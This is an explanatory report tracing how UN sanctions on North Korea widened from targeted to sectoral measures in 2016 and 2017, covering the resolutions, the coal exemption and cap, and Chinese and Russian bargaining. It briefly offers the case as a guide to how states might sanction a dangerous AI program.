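# From targeted to sectoral sanctions: North Korea in 2016 and 2017, and the case of a dangerous AI program

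## UN sanctions on North Korea before 2016

The United Nations has imposed sanctions on North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), since October 2006, when the country first tested a nuclear weapon. Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or diplomatic contact that some states (the senders) impose on another (the target) to change or limit its behavior. For nearly ten years, the UN sanctions covered weapons, the goods and money used to make them, and luxuries for the ruling elite. Between March 2016 and December 2017, five further resolutions extended them to most of North Korea's ordinary trade. Governments could one day use the same powers against a dangerous AI program, meaning AI development by a state, or by a firm it shelters, that other states judge a threat to international security. North Korea's case offers some guidance on how far such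 measures might spread.

### The Security Council and its powers

The Security Council, the UN body responsible for international peace and security, imposes UN sanctions. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes to pass, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. China, North Korea's main trading partner, could therefore have blocked any of the measures described below. China and Russia voted for all of them, so the early resolutions are a fair indication of what the two governments would accept at the time.

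The Security Council's power to bind other states rests on Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists. It may then use Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, including "complete or partial interruption of economic relations", or Article 42, which covers military action. Article 41 therefore supports both a travel ban on one official and an embargo on a whole country. Article 50 gives a third state that suffers special economic problems from carrying out sanctions a right to consult the Council, but not a right to compensation.

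Every member state must carry out what the Security Council "decides" under Chapter VII, but states may decline to do what it only "calls upon" them to do. Several of the measures against North Korea began as requests and became binding only years later.

Two bodies have overseen the sanctions day to day. The 1718 Committee, made up of all fifteen Security Council members, is named after the resolution that created it in 2006. It keeps the list of sanctioned people and organizations, rules on exemptions and examines reported violations. From 2009, a Panel of Experts investigated for it. According to the United Nations, the panel's members were specialists in fields such as missiles, customs, finance and shipping. They could gather evidence and make recommendations, but they could not punish anyone, and they relied on governments and companies to answer their questions. They sent 1,068 letters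 in 2016, according to the Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718* (2016).

The Panel ended on 30 April 2024. A month earlier, thirteen Security Council members had voted to renew it, China had abstained and Russia had voted against, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records. In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN to continue the work, according to a summary of the regime by Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council.

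### Targeted, sectoral and comprehensive sanctions

The simplest way to sort sanctions is by how much of a country's economy they affect. Targeted sanctions apply only to named people, firms, weapons or weapons-related goods. Sectoral sanctions ban or limit a whole line of trade, such as coal, textiles or oil, whoever the trader is. Comprehensive sanctions ban nearly all trade and finance with a country. The boundaries are not sharp, because enough sectoral sanctions together come close to comprehensive ones.

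Scholars often use "targeted" more broadly. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018), in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*, count individual, diplomatic, financial and sectoral measures all as targeted, since each singles out a person, firm, region or sector rather than the whole country. This is reasonable, but it groups a coal ban, which can put thousands of miners out of work, with a freeze on one arms dealer's bank account, and that difference matters a great deal for North Korea.

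Their typology is more helpful for classifying what sanctions are meant to do. The codebook of the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), the research group behind the datasets, codes each phase of a sanctions regime by whether the Council meant to coerce the target into changing its behavior, to constrain it by making forbidden activities harder, or to signal that it had broken a norm. One resolution can do all three. The Council tried to coerce North Korea into giving up its nuclear weapons, to constrain it by cutting off the supply of missile parts, and to signal to other states as much as to North Korea that it was defending the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue in *How and when do sanctions work?* that each purpose needs its own test of success, because a measure that fails to coerce may still constrain. UN sanctions fail more often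 than they succeed at each of the three purposes.

The Council's preference for narrow sanctions came out of its experience with Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed an embargo which, as Francesco Giumelli writes in *Understanding United Nations targeted sanctions* (2015), covered all goods coming in and out of the country. Medicine and some food were exempt, but ordinary Iraqis still went short of both through the 1990s, while Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite Iraq as a case where an authoritarian government shifted the losses onto its opponents, rewarded its supporters and tightened its hold on power. Sanctions that hurt the population and strengthened the ruler were hard to defend, and from the mid-1990s the Council kept new sanctions targeted. These were meant, as the Graduate Institute in Geneva puts it, to reach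 leaders and their principal supporters and spare the general population.

Targeted sanctions can become comprehensive, however. The Consortium's codebook notes two regimes that did, those on the former Yugoslavia and Haiti. Both date from the early 1990s, before the lesson of Iraq was widely understood.

### The resolutions of 2006 to 2013

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the Council adopted resolution 1718 five days later. The resolution explicitly cited Chapter VII, which made its measures binding. Earlier resolutions on the country had not done so, according to the American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*. The Council banned the sale to North Korea of heavy weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, and of goods on international lists of nuclear and missile technology, and it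 barred North Korea from exporting the same things. It provided for travel bans and for freezing listed people's and companies' money and property abroad. It also banned sales of luxury goods to the country but left each government to decide what counted as a luxury.

For two and a half years the asset freezes and travel bans applied to nobody, because the Committee had not put anyone on its list. North Korea had returned to disarmament talks soon after the resolution, and the Arms Control Association reported that governments therefore did not use all the measures available to them. The Committee made its first listings in April 2009, after North Korea launched a long-range rocket. They included the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), the country's main arms dealer, and Tanchon Commercial Bank, which handled the money for arms sales.

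North Korea conducted a second nuclear test on 25 May 2009. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874* (2009) extended the export ban to all North Korean arms and the import ban to all arms except small arms and light weapons. It called on states to inspect cargo if they had reasonable grounds to suspect it contained banned goods, though inspections on the high seas required the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. It also called on states to block money that could contribute to the weapons programs, and to make no new grants or cheap loans to North Korea except for humanitarian, development or disarmament purposes.

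The Security Council tried to leave legal commerce alone. It required states to refuse fuel to suspect North Korean ships, but added that the paragraph was "not intended to affect legal economic activities". In the preamble, it stated that it did not intend to harm civilians, and it repeated that sentence in later resolutions.

On 12 December 2012 North Korea put a satellite into orbit on a rocket that used ballistic missile technology. The Council responded modestly with *Resolution 2087* (2013). It added four people and six organizations to the sanctions list, including the head of the satellite control center, and deplored the use of "bulk cash" (banknotes carried across borders) to get around the financial measures. The resolution also included a trigger clause, which commits the Council to further measures after another test or launch. In this one, the Council expressed its "determination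 to take significant action". North Korea tested a third nuclear device three weeks later, on 12 February 2013.

*Resolution 2094* (2013), which the Council adopted on 7 March, mainly turned requests into obligations. In 2009 the Council had called on states to block funds that could help the weapons programs, inspect suspect cargo on their territory and withhold export credits that might support the programs. It now required all three, and the financial rule also covered bulk cash. States also had to expel North Koreans who worked for listed organizations or helped to evade sanctions. The Council added a short list of technical goods, such as corrosion-resistant valves for uranium plants, and gave examples of luxury goods for the first time. *Security Council tightens sanctions on DPR Korea* (UN News, 2013) mentions pearl jewelry and race cars among these examples. The Council also strengthened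 the trigger clause, in which it now promised "further significant measures".

Up to this point, the Council had therefore escalated mostly by giving its measures more legal force. A bank had to refuse a payment, or a port to search a container, only if someone had grounds to connect it with weapons, a listed person or entity, or sanctions evasion. A Chinese steel mill could still buy North Korean coal from an unlisted trader, and a clothing brand could have its coats sewn in North Korea, without violating the sanctions.

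### Evasion and the limits of the early measures

These rules depended on someone recognizing a forbidden transaction, and North Korean traders became good at disguising them. The Panel's first report (UN Security Council, 2010) analyzed four arms shipments that governments had reported since resolution 1874. The shippers had mislabeled containers, falsified cargo manifests, altered the names of sender and recipient, and worked through layers of intermediaries, shell companies and banks. In January 2013 the Council added names linked to similar methods. They included an alias that KOMID used to buy parts and a company that arranged KOMID's shipments and had an office in a Hong Kong tower block. The Council also added a bank that had moved money for an arms exporter in ways that circumvented the sanctions, and had dealt with two Iranian banks in 2007 and 2008.

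A list of names is slow to catch up with this, because registering a new front company takes far less time than adding one to the list. The Committee's report gives 39 people and 42 organizations at the end of 2016. Subtracting the additions that the United Nations recorded that year leaves 12 people and 20 organizations, the result of nearly seven years of listing from April 2009.

North Korea also replaced the trading partners it lost. According to Haggard and Zhang's *China-DPRK Trade* (2024), China, South Korea and Japan each had about a fifth of its trade in 2000. Japan's share then shrank, and China's grew to replace it. Total trade reached $7.6 billion in 2014, which 38 North's *North Korea’s Foreign Trade* (2015) describes as the highest value since preferential trade with the socialist bloc ended in 1990. Haggard and Zhang describe the luxury ban as weakly enforced and the other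 early measures as narrowly tied to weapons. They add that for several months after resolution 1874, China's customs office recorded trade with North Korea under a category for unspecified Asian countries.

The growth of trade should not count as a failure of the sanctions, since the Council had not tried to stop it, and Haggard and Zhang allow that trade might have grown faster without them. The nuclear tests are stronger evidence of failure. The sanctions were meant to keep parts from the weapons program and to press the government into giving up its weapons, but they had not prevented a second and a third test, and they had left the government's income largely intact. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also find that sanctions work best when the target does not expect them, because a government with warning can stockpile and find new markets. North Korea had years of warning, and after January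 2013 the trigger clauses gave it more.

### North Korea's trade in 2015

North Korea publishes almost no economic statistics, so outsiders estimate its trade from the customs records of its trading partners. KOTRA, South Korea's state trade agency, usually compiles these records. For 2015, as Customs Today reported, KOTRA put exports at $2.7 billion and imports at $3.55 billion. Total trade was down by nearly a fifth from the record high of 2014, and KOTRA attributed the fall to lower prices for coal and other goods and to China's economic slowdown.

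China accounted for 91.3 percent of this trade, up from 24.8 percent in 2000, according to the Hyundai Research Institute's figure for that year. KOTRA's figures exclude trade with South Korea, most of which passed through the Kaesong Industrial Complex, a zone just north of the border where South Korean firms employed North Korean workers. The OECD includes that trade and puts China's share for 2015 at 64 percent. South Korea closed Kaesong in February 2016, and China's share on the OECD's measure rose to 88 percent that year. Other countries bought much less from North Korea. Pakistan bought $43.1 million of its goods in 2015 and Burkina Faso $32.8 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *North Korea's economy grew nearly 4% last year* (2017).

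Coal was North Korea's largest export. QuizzClub's *What was the top export of North Korea in 2015?* reproduces figures from the Observatory of Economic Complexity, a trade-data project, that put coal at $951 million out of total exports of $2.83 billion, or about a third. A quiz site is a poor authority, but North Korean Economy Watch's *North Korea’s trade volume in 2014* (2015) reports a similar share from KOTRA for 2014, 37.2 percent, on coal sales of $1.18 billion. Clothing came next, with woven coats and suits alone bringing in about $550 million in 2015, nearly a fifth of exports. The cloth was largely imported, and synthetic fabric was the second-largest import, at $138 million.

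The largest recorded import was refined petroleum, at $186 million, but this figure understates the country's dependence on foreign oil. North Korea produces practically no oil, and most of its crude comes from China, which stopped reporting these deliveries in its customs data in 2014. Haggard and Zhang cite an estimate of about $500 million for the unreported crude in 2014 or 2015. KOTRA's figure for all fossil fuel imports in 2014 was $750 million. Russia, a minor supplier, sold North Korea goods worth some $78 million in 2015, and *Russian trade with North Korea in 2015* (2016) classes 83 percent of them as mineral products, the customs category that includes fuel. Brown (2018) notes that the power grid runs on coal and hydropower in roughly equal parts, although the coal plants need some fuel oil to start. Trucks, tractors, fishing boats and the army have no alternative to oil.

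North Korea imported more than it exported, by about $850 million in 2015. According to Brown, it covered the gap in these years with some foreign aid, earnings from services, illicit business, and money sent home by tens of thousands of workers abroad. Little of this appears in any customs record.

All this trade was small compared with that of most countries. Haggard and Zhang estimate that it peaked at a little over 20 percent of national income in 2013 and 2014, against an average above 80 percent for South Korea. But it was concentrated in a few goods and, above all, in one partner. According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, sanctions can succeed only if the target already trades enough with the sender for the loss to matter. The United States, which pressed hardest for tougher measures, had almost no trade with North Korea left to cut.

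## How each weapons test led to the next resolution

The United States had so little trade with North Korea that it could put pressure on the country's economy only through other states, above all China. Over the next two years the Security Council followed much the same procedure five times. After North Korea tested a nuclear device or a long-range missile, American and Chinese diplomats negotiated a draft resolution, and the other members had a few days, sometimes only one, to study it. The Council adopted every draft unanimously and promised further measures if North Korea tested again.

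The table shows the number of days from the latest test or launch to the vote, except for resolution 2270, where the count starts from the nuclear test of January 2016. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has the range to reach another continent.

| Resolution | Test or launch | Days to vote | Main new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 (2 March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test, 6 January 2016 | 56 | Bans on mineral exports, with an exemption for some coal and iron |
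| 2321 (30 November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 82 | Yearly cap on coal exports |
| 2371 (5 August 2017) | ICBM launches, 3 and 28 July 2017 | 8 | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (11 September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 8 | Ban on textile exports and first limits on oil imports |
| 2397 (22 December 2017) | ICBM launch, 28 November 2017 | 24 | Much lower limit on refined oil, ban on machinery imports, return of workers abroad |

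### From test to vote

Resolution 2270 took seven weeks to negotiate, compared with less than four weeks for the resolution that followed the 2013 nuclear test. Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2016) attributes the delay to the usual differences between China and the United States and to the complexity of the new measures, which included the first "sectoral" ones. On 25 February, the United States presented the draft it had agreed with China to the rest of the Council. It wanted a quick vote so that North Korea would have no time to take precautions. Russia delayed the vote until it had negotiated changes, as Reuters reported in *UN delays vote on tough new North Korea sanctions at Russia's request* (2016). The next resolution, 2321, took nearly three months. 38 North's *Recycling the Playbook* (2016) treats that delay as evidence that China disliked sanctions as much as before.

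The resolutions of 2017 came faster, though the dates from which the intervals are counted exaggerate the difference. The United States and China had discussed what became resolution 2371 for several weeks, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Resolution Vote* (2017), and North Korea had launched its first ICBM 33 days before the vote. After the launch of 28 November, most Council members did not at first think another resolution should be the immediate response. The United States and China discussed resolution 2397 in the last week before the vote, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017).

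The rest of the Council had little influence on the texts. After the vote on resolution 2270, Malaysia said it would have liked more time to avoid a "fait accompli", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016). Even Russia complained in August 2017 that it had too little time to study resolution 2371, which the United States circulated the day before the vote. Members had one day to consider resolution 2397. The unanimous votes are therefore good evidence that China and the United States had agreed, but weaker evidence of what the elected members would have chosen.

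The Council responded more strongly to nuclear tests than to missile tests. Sander-Zakre's *North Korea Hit With New Sanctions* counts two nuclear tests and more than 20 missile launches in the year to November 2016, but the Council imposed new sanctions only after the nuclear tests. In the first five months of 2017, it responded to nine ballistic missile tests with press statements. On 2 June it adopted resolution 2356, which added 14 people and four organizations to the sanctions list but introduced no new kind of measure.

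Security Council Report's *Adoption of Resolution on the DPRK with New Sanctions Designations* (2017) mentions reports that the United States had also proposed limits on crude oil and on the earnings of North Korean workers abroad. Diplomats widely understood that China would not agree to such steps without a nuclear test or an ICBM launch. North Korea launched two ICBMs in July and tested its most powerful nuclear device in September, and by the middle of that month the Council had imposed limits on both oil and workers. The tests thus determined when the Council acted, but the United States had wanted some of the measures for months.

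### Trigger clauses

The trigger clauses gave the Council a reason to go further each time. In March 2016 Spain's ambassador, who chaired the 1718 Committee, reminded the Council of the trigger clause in resolution 2094 and said the members therefore had "no other choice", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *7638th meeting* (2016). The Council repeated its promise of "further significant measures" in resolutions 2270 and 2371.

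The word "further" meant that each resolution had to go beyond the one before. In resolution 2270, the Council ordered states to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea, whereas previously they had needed grounds for suspicion. It also added 16 people and 12 organizations to the sanctions list and required states to close North Korean bank branches on their territory. After that, few significant targeted measures remained, and most of what the Council could still restrict was ordinary trade.

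In the same paragraph the Council also offered to "suspend or lift" measures if North Korea complied, and Japan's ambassador drew attention to the offer in March 2016. The Council promised new sanctions after a single test or launch, but it did not say which steps short of full disarmament would bring relief. Venezuela, which voted for resolution 2270, asked for clear benchmarks for lifting the measures, but the Council did not set any.

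### The revenue argument

The United States justified restricting coal mines and clothing factories with the revenue argument: any export income can fund weapons, so civilian trade is a proper target. It needed this argument because a promise to do more after each test does not explain why the Council should restrict those industries.

After the vote on resolution 2270, Samantha Power, the American ambassador, said that North Korea earned a significant share of its weapons money by mining natural resources and selling them abroad. She put coal exports at about $1 billion a year and iron ore exports at at least $200 million. Limiting these sales would make it harder for the government to pay for its weapons programs.

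The Council as a whole adopted this reasoning gradually. In the preamble of resolution 2270, it named only arms sales as a source of money for the weapons programs. But the resolution's livelihood exemption already implied that coal and iron sales might well fund them too, because it let states keep buying North Korean coal and iron only if the purchase served solely people's livelihoods and was "unrelated to generating revenue" for the programs.

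The preamble of the August 2017 resolution still mentioned only arms sales. In a later paragraph, which Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau (2018) reproduces, the UN Security Council stated that North Korea used the earnings of its workers abroad to support its nuclear and missile programs. In the preamble of *Resolution 2397* (2017), the Council gave a fuller justification, acknowledging that income from coal, iron, lead, textiles, seafood, various metals and workers' wages helped to pay for the weapons programs. By then it had already banned all the exports it named.

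The argument has some force. Money is interchangeable, so a dollar from coal can buy a missile part, or pay for something else and free another dollar for the part. North Korea's government controls most foreign trade, so export income reaches it more directly than it would in a market economy. The weapons programs also need foreign currency, which is scarce there, to buy whatever they cannot make at home.

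The weakness of this argument is that it applies to anything that earns or saves the government money, so it sets no limit on what to sanction. If coal money can fund weapons, so can money from shirts, squid or a waiter's wages in Beijing. Even food aid could free money for missiles by replacing food the government would otherwise have to buy. The argument also doesn't establish how much less a government will spend on weapons when its income falls. In the preamble of resolution 2397, the Council gave no estimate of how much of the income from any of these goods went to the weapons programs.

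Power's speech illustrates this second difficulty. She argued that North Korea's leaders consistently put weapons before their people's basic needs, and that they would rather "grow" their nuclear program than their own children. If that is right, a government that loses income will cut other spending before its weapons budget. Power anticipated this objection, saying that the government was responsible for its people's suffering and that the resolution was not meant to add to it. Her reply addresses who is to blame, but it does not make the weapons program any easier to limit by restricting the coal trade.

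Supporters of the resolutions increasingly described them by how much income they would take from North Korea. After the vote on resolution 2321, a diplomat told reporters that it would cost the country about $800 million a year in foreign currency (Japan's Mission to the United Nations, 2016). Power's successor, Nikki Haley, said that resolution 2371 would cut North Korea's exports by a third (UN Security Council, 2017). Japan's ambassador expected the textile ban in resolution 2375 to take away another $800 million, according to the United Nations summary of that meeting. These estimates may overlap, but they total about $2.5 billion, close to the value of all North Korea's exports in 2015.

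*The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measures what share of the goods North Korea traded before 2016 came under UN sanctions. The share rose from zero to 20 percent after resolution 2270 and to almost 60 percent by the end of 2017. For exports alone it reached 88 percent. These figures cover what the Council restricted on paper, not how much trade stopped. For example, coal was such a large part of trade that the 20 percent must include it, but the livelihood exemption still allowed China to buy it.

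The gap between exports and total trade fits the revenue argument. Exports earn foreign currency and imports use it up, so the argument gives a reason to ban exports but almost none to ban imports. Kim and colleagues find that the Council's import restrictions concentrated on machinery and petroleum and left out major civilian goods such as wheat flour, soybean oil and woven fabric. At the end of 2017, North Korea could still legally import cloth, although it could no longer export coats made from it.

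Some observers saw early that the sanctions were moving toward a full embargo. Snyder, a Korea specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that, on paper, resolution 2321 essentially called for an economic quarantine. The law firm Steptoe, advising companies in 2017, described the resolutions as "stepwise progress toward a complete, worldwide economic embargo". In this report's terms, the Council had moved from targeted to sectoral sanctions and, for exports, most of the way to comprehensive ones.

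### What China and Russia wanted

China and Russia limited the sanctions, since the revenue argument set no limit. Both opposed North Korea's nuclear weapons and condemned its tests. They also wanted to avoid a war or a collapse on their borders and to revive the Six-Party Talks, the negotiations among the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States that had stopped in 2009. In March 2016 China's ambassador told the Council that its resolutions could not fundamentally resolve the nuclear issue. His Russian colleague said that states should not use resolution 2270 to "choke off the North Korean economy".

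The record of their influence is clearest for resolution 2375. This time the United States circulated its draft to the whole Council on 6 September 2017, before China had agreed to it, and Haley had already announced that she wanted a vote on the 11th. Human Rights Voices, an advocacy group, published what appears to be this first draft, which contained a total ban on oil exports to North Korea. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that American diplomats negotiated with China late into the night before the vote and broadly weakened the proposal.

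Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017) lists what changed between the first draft and the final text. Negotiators replaced the oil embargo with limits, which left crude oil at its current level. They removed North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, from the proposed sanctions list, along with three of the four other senior officials and three of the six organizations. The first draft had allowed states to use "all necessary measures", a phrase that can include armed force, to inspect certain ships on the high seas. The final text still required the flag state's consent. A complete ban on employing North Koreans abroad became a ban on new work permits, with an exception for existing contracts. China and Russia both employed many North Korean workers, and several other Council members worried about the workers' families. Russia could also keep exporting its own coal through the North Korean port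 of Rajin.

The United States may have asked for more than it expected to get, so the list probably overstates what China and Russia won. But they bargained for similar concessions in December. According to Security Council Report, the United States wanted lower limits on both crude and refined oil than China would accept, and China objected to sanctioning several higher-level officials. The draft that the United States circulated on 21 December gave states 12 months to send North Korean workers home, which was already longer than it had first proposed, and the resolution adopted the next day extended the deadline to 24 months.

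China and Russia protected the crude oil supply, the top leadership and some of their own business interests, and accepted bans on most of North Korea's exports. This bargaining made the resolutions milder, but in one respect it also made them less targeted. The negotiators dropped a travel ban and asset freeze on Kim, which would have been targeted sanctions in the strictest sense, and kept the textile ban, which affected a whole industry.

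### Why they still voted yes

Neither China nor Russia had to vote for these resolutions. One reason to agree was that North Korea's tests damaged China's own interests by giving South Korea and the United States grounds to install THAAD, an American anti-missile system that China regarded as a threat to its security. Russia also objected to the system. A vote in favor committed China to less than it might seem, because China would do most of the enforcing. 38 North judged that the coal cap's success depended entirely on China and found it hard to imagine China making the cuts.

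The United States could also put pressure on China outside the Council, through secondary sanctions. These penalize foreign companies and banks for dealing with the target, often by cutting them off from the American financial system. In June 2017 the US Treasury proposed cutting off the Bank of Dandong, a Chinese bank near the North Korean border. Ten days after the vote on resolution 2375, President Donald Trump signed an order that allowed similar penalties against any foreign bank that knowingly handled significant trade with North Korea. China could not negotiate the terms of an American order as it could the wording of a UN resolution. It is hard to tell how much this pressure influenced Beijing, though Russia was already complaining about "unilateral sanctions" in March 2016.

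The risk of war was another factor. In September 2017 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called North Korea "the most dangerous crisis we face today", and North Korea accused the United States of wanting war. In December Guterres warned that miscalculation might lead the two sides into a military confrontation. China and Russia preferred sanctions to an American attack, and a veto would have given the United States less reason to work through the Council. By taking part, they could keep any authorization of force out of the text and have the Council repeat its support for talks. The threat of war probably mattered more in 2017 than in 2016, which may help explain why China agreed so much faster in 2017.

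### The petroleum clause and the vetoes of May 2022

In resolution 2397 the Council went beyond its usual promise and named the next measure. Under the resolution, if North Korea tests another nuclear device, or launches a missile that can reach intercontinental range or would help it develop one that can, the Council "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum". The Council used the binding word "decides", but it was instructing only itself. It would still need a new resolution to cut the oil supply, and any permanent member could veto one.

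On 24 March 2022, North Korea launched its first ICBM in more than four years, and the United States announced the next day that it would propose a new resolution. China and Russia said in the first round of talks in April that they would not support it, and then took little further part, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday's Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022). The United States first proposed to halve the amount of oil that states could supply to North Korea. Some other members objected that the existing limit was already below the country's needs and that a deeper cut might punish the population without affecting the weapons programs. The final draft included a 25 percent cut, a ban on supplying tobacco, and sanctions on the Lazarus Group, which reportedly carries out cyberattacks for North Korean intelligence.

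The Council voted on 26 May, a day after North Korea launched another ICBM and two other missiles. Thirteen members voted in favor, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) calls this the first split in the Council since it began to punish North Korea in 2006.

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, invoked the petroleum clause. She counted six ICBM launches since the start of the year and Security Council Report counts two, but either number met the clause's condition. China's ambassador replied that relying on sanctions would not help. He blamed the tension on the United States, which he said had failed to respond when North Korea took steps to reduce it in 2018. Russia's ambassador called further sanctions inhumane and said that those imposed since 2006 had not made the region secure. The United Nations' *Security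 Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022) also records that Japan's ambassador found these reasons unconvincing and pointed out that the Council had adopted resolution 2397 unanimously.

Japan had a point about consistency, since China had voted for sanctions in 2016 despite doubting that they could solve the problem. The biggest change by 2022 was in China's relationship with the United States. In explaining his vote, the Chinese ambassador also criticized American military strategy in the Indo-Pacific and cooperation on nuclear submarines. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier and was under heavy Western sanctions. The procedure of 2016 and 2017 had depended on agreement between the United States and China, with Russia's consent, and a trigger clause could not replace that agreement.

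The existing sanctions stayed in force after the vetoes. China and Russia had circulated a draft in October 2021 that would have eased them, but the sanctions have no end date, and lifting them would take a resolution that the United States, France or the United Kingdom could veto. Only the Panel of Experts needed regular renewal, so Russia was able to end it with a single veto in 2024.

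## Coal and metals: from an exemption to a cap to a ban

Almost all of North Korea's coal exports went to China. The Security Council gave this trade a vague exemption in March 2016, set a yearly cap that November, and banned it completely in August 2017. Chinese trade figures show fairly well what each measure changed. Tons below are metric tons.

### The livelihood exemption

Paragraph 29 of resolution 2270, reproduced in the United Nations' *7638th Meeting (AM)*, prohibited North Korea from selling coal, iron and iron ore and prohibited other states from buying them. Under the livelihood exemption, states could still buy if the sale was only for livelihood purposes and raised no money for weapons. The Council did not define livelihood purposes or specify whose livelihood counted or who would decide. It also did not limit the amount or require buyers to report purchases.

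The same resolution was stricter elsewhere. For example, a state could sell North Korea goods that the North Korean military might use if the sale was exclusively for livelihood purposes, but it had to notify the 1718 Committee in advance and explain how it would prevent misuse. The negotiators therefore knew how to write an exemption that someone could check, so the looser wording for coal was probably deliberate. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Why Did March 2016 U.N. Sanctions Not Curb China's Imports of Coal*, China negotiated this wording. Andrea Berger wrote in 38 North in December 2016 that "loophole" was the wrong word, because Beijing regarded the exemption as a key feature.

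China had a commercial interest in the coal as well as a political one. The coal North Korea sells is mostly anthracite, a hard coal. In 38 North's *The Myth of China's Coal Imports from North Korea* (2017), Yun Sun puts North Korea's share of China's anthracite imports in 2015 and 2016 at 80 to 85 percent. Shipments in 2016 equaled about 8 percent of China's own production.

On 5 April 2016 China's Ministry of Commerce and its customs administration issued Announcement No. 11 to implement the resolution. To use the exemption, an importer only had to give the local customs office a signed "letter of commitment" certifying that the coal was for the people's livelihood. The notice also did not define that term, which China Daily's *Beijing restricts trade with Pyongyang* (2016) translated as "the people's well-being". According to 38 North, China also argued that its imports were exempt because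 power stations and other users burned the coal for energy, which would mean that the livelihoods could be Chinese. Berger found it unclear whether officials ever checked the letters or penalized anyone for not having one.

From April to November 2016, China imported 15.0 million tons of North Korean coal, 6.5 percent more than in the same months of 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's analysis of Chinese customs data. Their value rose 4.8 percent to $761 million. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.N. cap on North Korean coal exports* (2017) gives a larger increase, 13 percent, for the same period. In November 2016, when reporters asked about the imports, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called them legal and cited the exemption.

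Most of this coal probably did not meet the condition as the Council had written it. In *DPRK Coal Exports to China Under New UN Sanctions*, the energy analysts von Hippel and Hayes (2017) assume that a North Korean miner earned about $100 a month and dug about four tons a day, 25 days a month. Wages therefore came to about $1 a ton, while Chinese importers were paying about $51. The rest covered the other costs of mining and transport or went to the state, the mine operators and the elite. Some of the state's share may have paid for food or medicine, but the exemption depended on how North Korea spent the money after the sale, which neither Chinese importers nor customs officers at the border could check.

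### The cap and its arithmetic

After the fifth nuclear test, the Council added a measurable condition. Paragraph 26 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321* (2016) capped North Korea's total coal exports from 2017 at $400,870,018 or 7.5 million tons a year, whichever was lower. The resolution kept the livelihood condition, specified that it meant the livelihood of North Koreans, and excluded any seller or middleman linked to the weapons programs or to sanctions evasion.

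The cap worked through monthly reports. Each state that bought coal had to report the tonnage to the 1718 Committee within 30 days of the end of the month. The Panel of Experts estimated the average price of North Korean coal for that month, and the Committee's secretary multiplied the tonnage by the price to get the value. The Committee published the running total on its website. The secretary had to notify all member states when the total reached 75, 90 and 95 percent of the yearly limit. At 95 percent, states had to stop buying coal for the rest of the year. The Council later used a similar procedure for refined oil.

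At a price of about $53.45 a ton ($400,870,018 divided by 7.5 million tons), coal exports would reach the value and tonnage limits at the same time. They would reach the tonnage limit first if coal were cheaper than that, and the value limit first if it were more expensive.

| Average price per ton | Limit reached first | Largest legal exports | Largest legal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Tonnage | 7.5 million tons | $300 million |
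| $53.45 | Both together | 7.5 million tons | $401 million |
| $80 | Value | 5.0 million tons | $401 million |
| $100 | Value | 4.0 million tons | $401 million |
| $130 | Value | 3.1 million tons | $401 million |

The value limit follows from the revenue argument, since it capped North Korea's legal coal earnings at $401 million a year, whatever the price of coal. The tonnage limit covered cases where traders sold large amounts cheaply or declared less than they had paid.

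The Council probably expected the two limits to have about the same effect, because $53.45 a ton was close to the price Chinese importers had been paying during 2016. But China was cutting its excess coal production that year, which pushed prices up. 38 North calculated from Chinese customs data that North Korean coal cost about $80 a ton by early 2017. At that price the value limit would stop the trade at about 5 million tons, roughly a quarter of the 19 million tons China had imported in 2015.

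Von Hippel and Hayes seem to have overlooked the value limit. They estimated that the cap would cost North Korea $700 million to $1 billion a year at prices of $80 to $100 a ton, but they assumed it could still sell 7.5 million tons. Applying the value limit to their figures gives a loss of about $900 million to $1.35 billion. The cap was therefore stricter than their estimate implied, provided that China observed it.

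The price estimate could also have become a way around the cap. Berger warned in 38 North that the United States might read the resolution's "average (mean) price" as a world price, and China might read it as the lower price its own companies paid. A lower price would let China buy more coal before it reached the value limit. In practice, the Committee valued China's purchases in January and February 2017 at $231 million, close to the $219 million that Chinese customs recorded. At the price of anthracite inside China, about $130 a ton, the same coal would have been worth $347 million, or 87 percent of the yearly limit.

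### Would China comply?

Berger's prediction that China would not make the cuts rested partly on a comparison with Iran. From 2012 the United States had persuaded Iran's customers to reduce or end their oil purchases. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1 million in 2015. But Iran had about ten major foreign markets, and most of the buyers were state-run companies. North Korea's only major market was China, where hundreds of small and medium-sized companies bought its coal.

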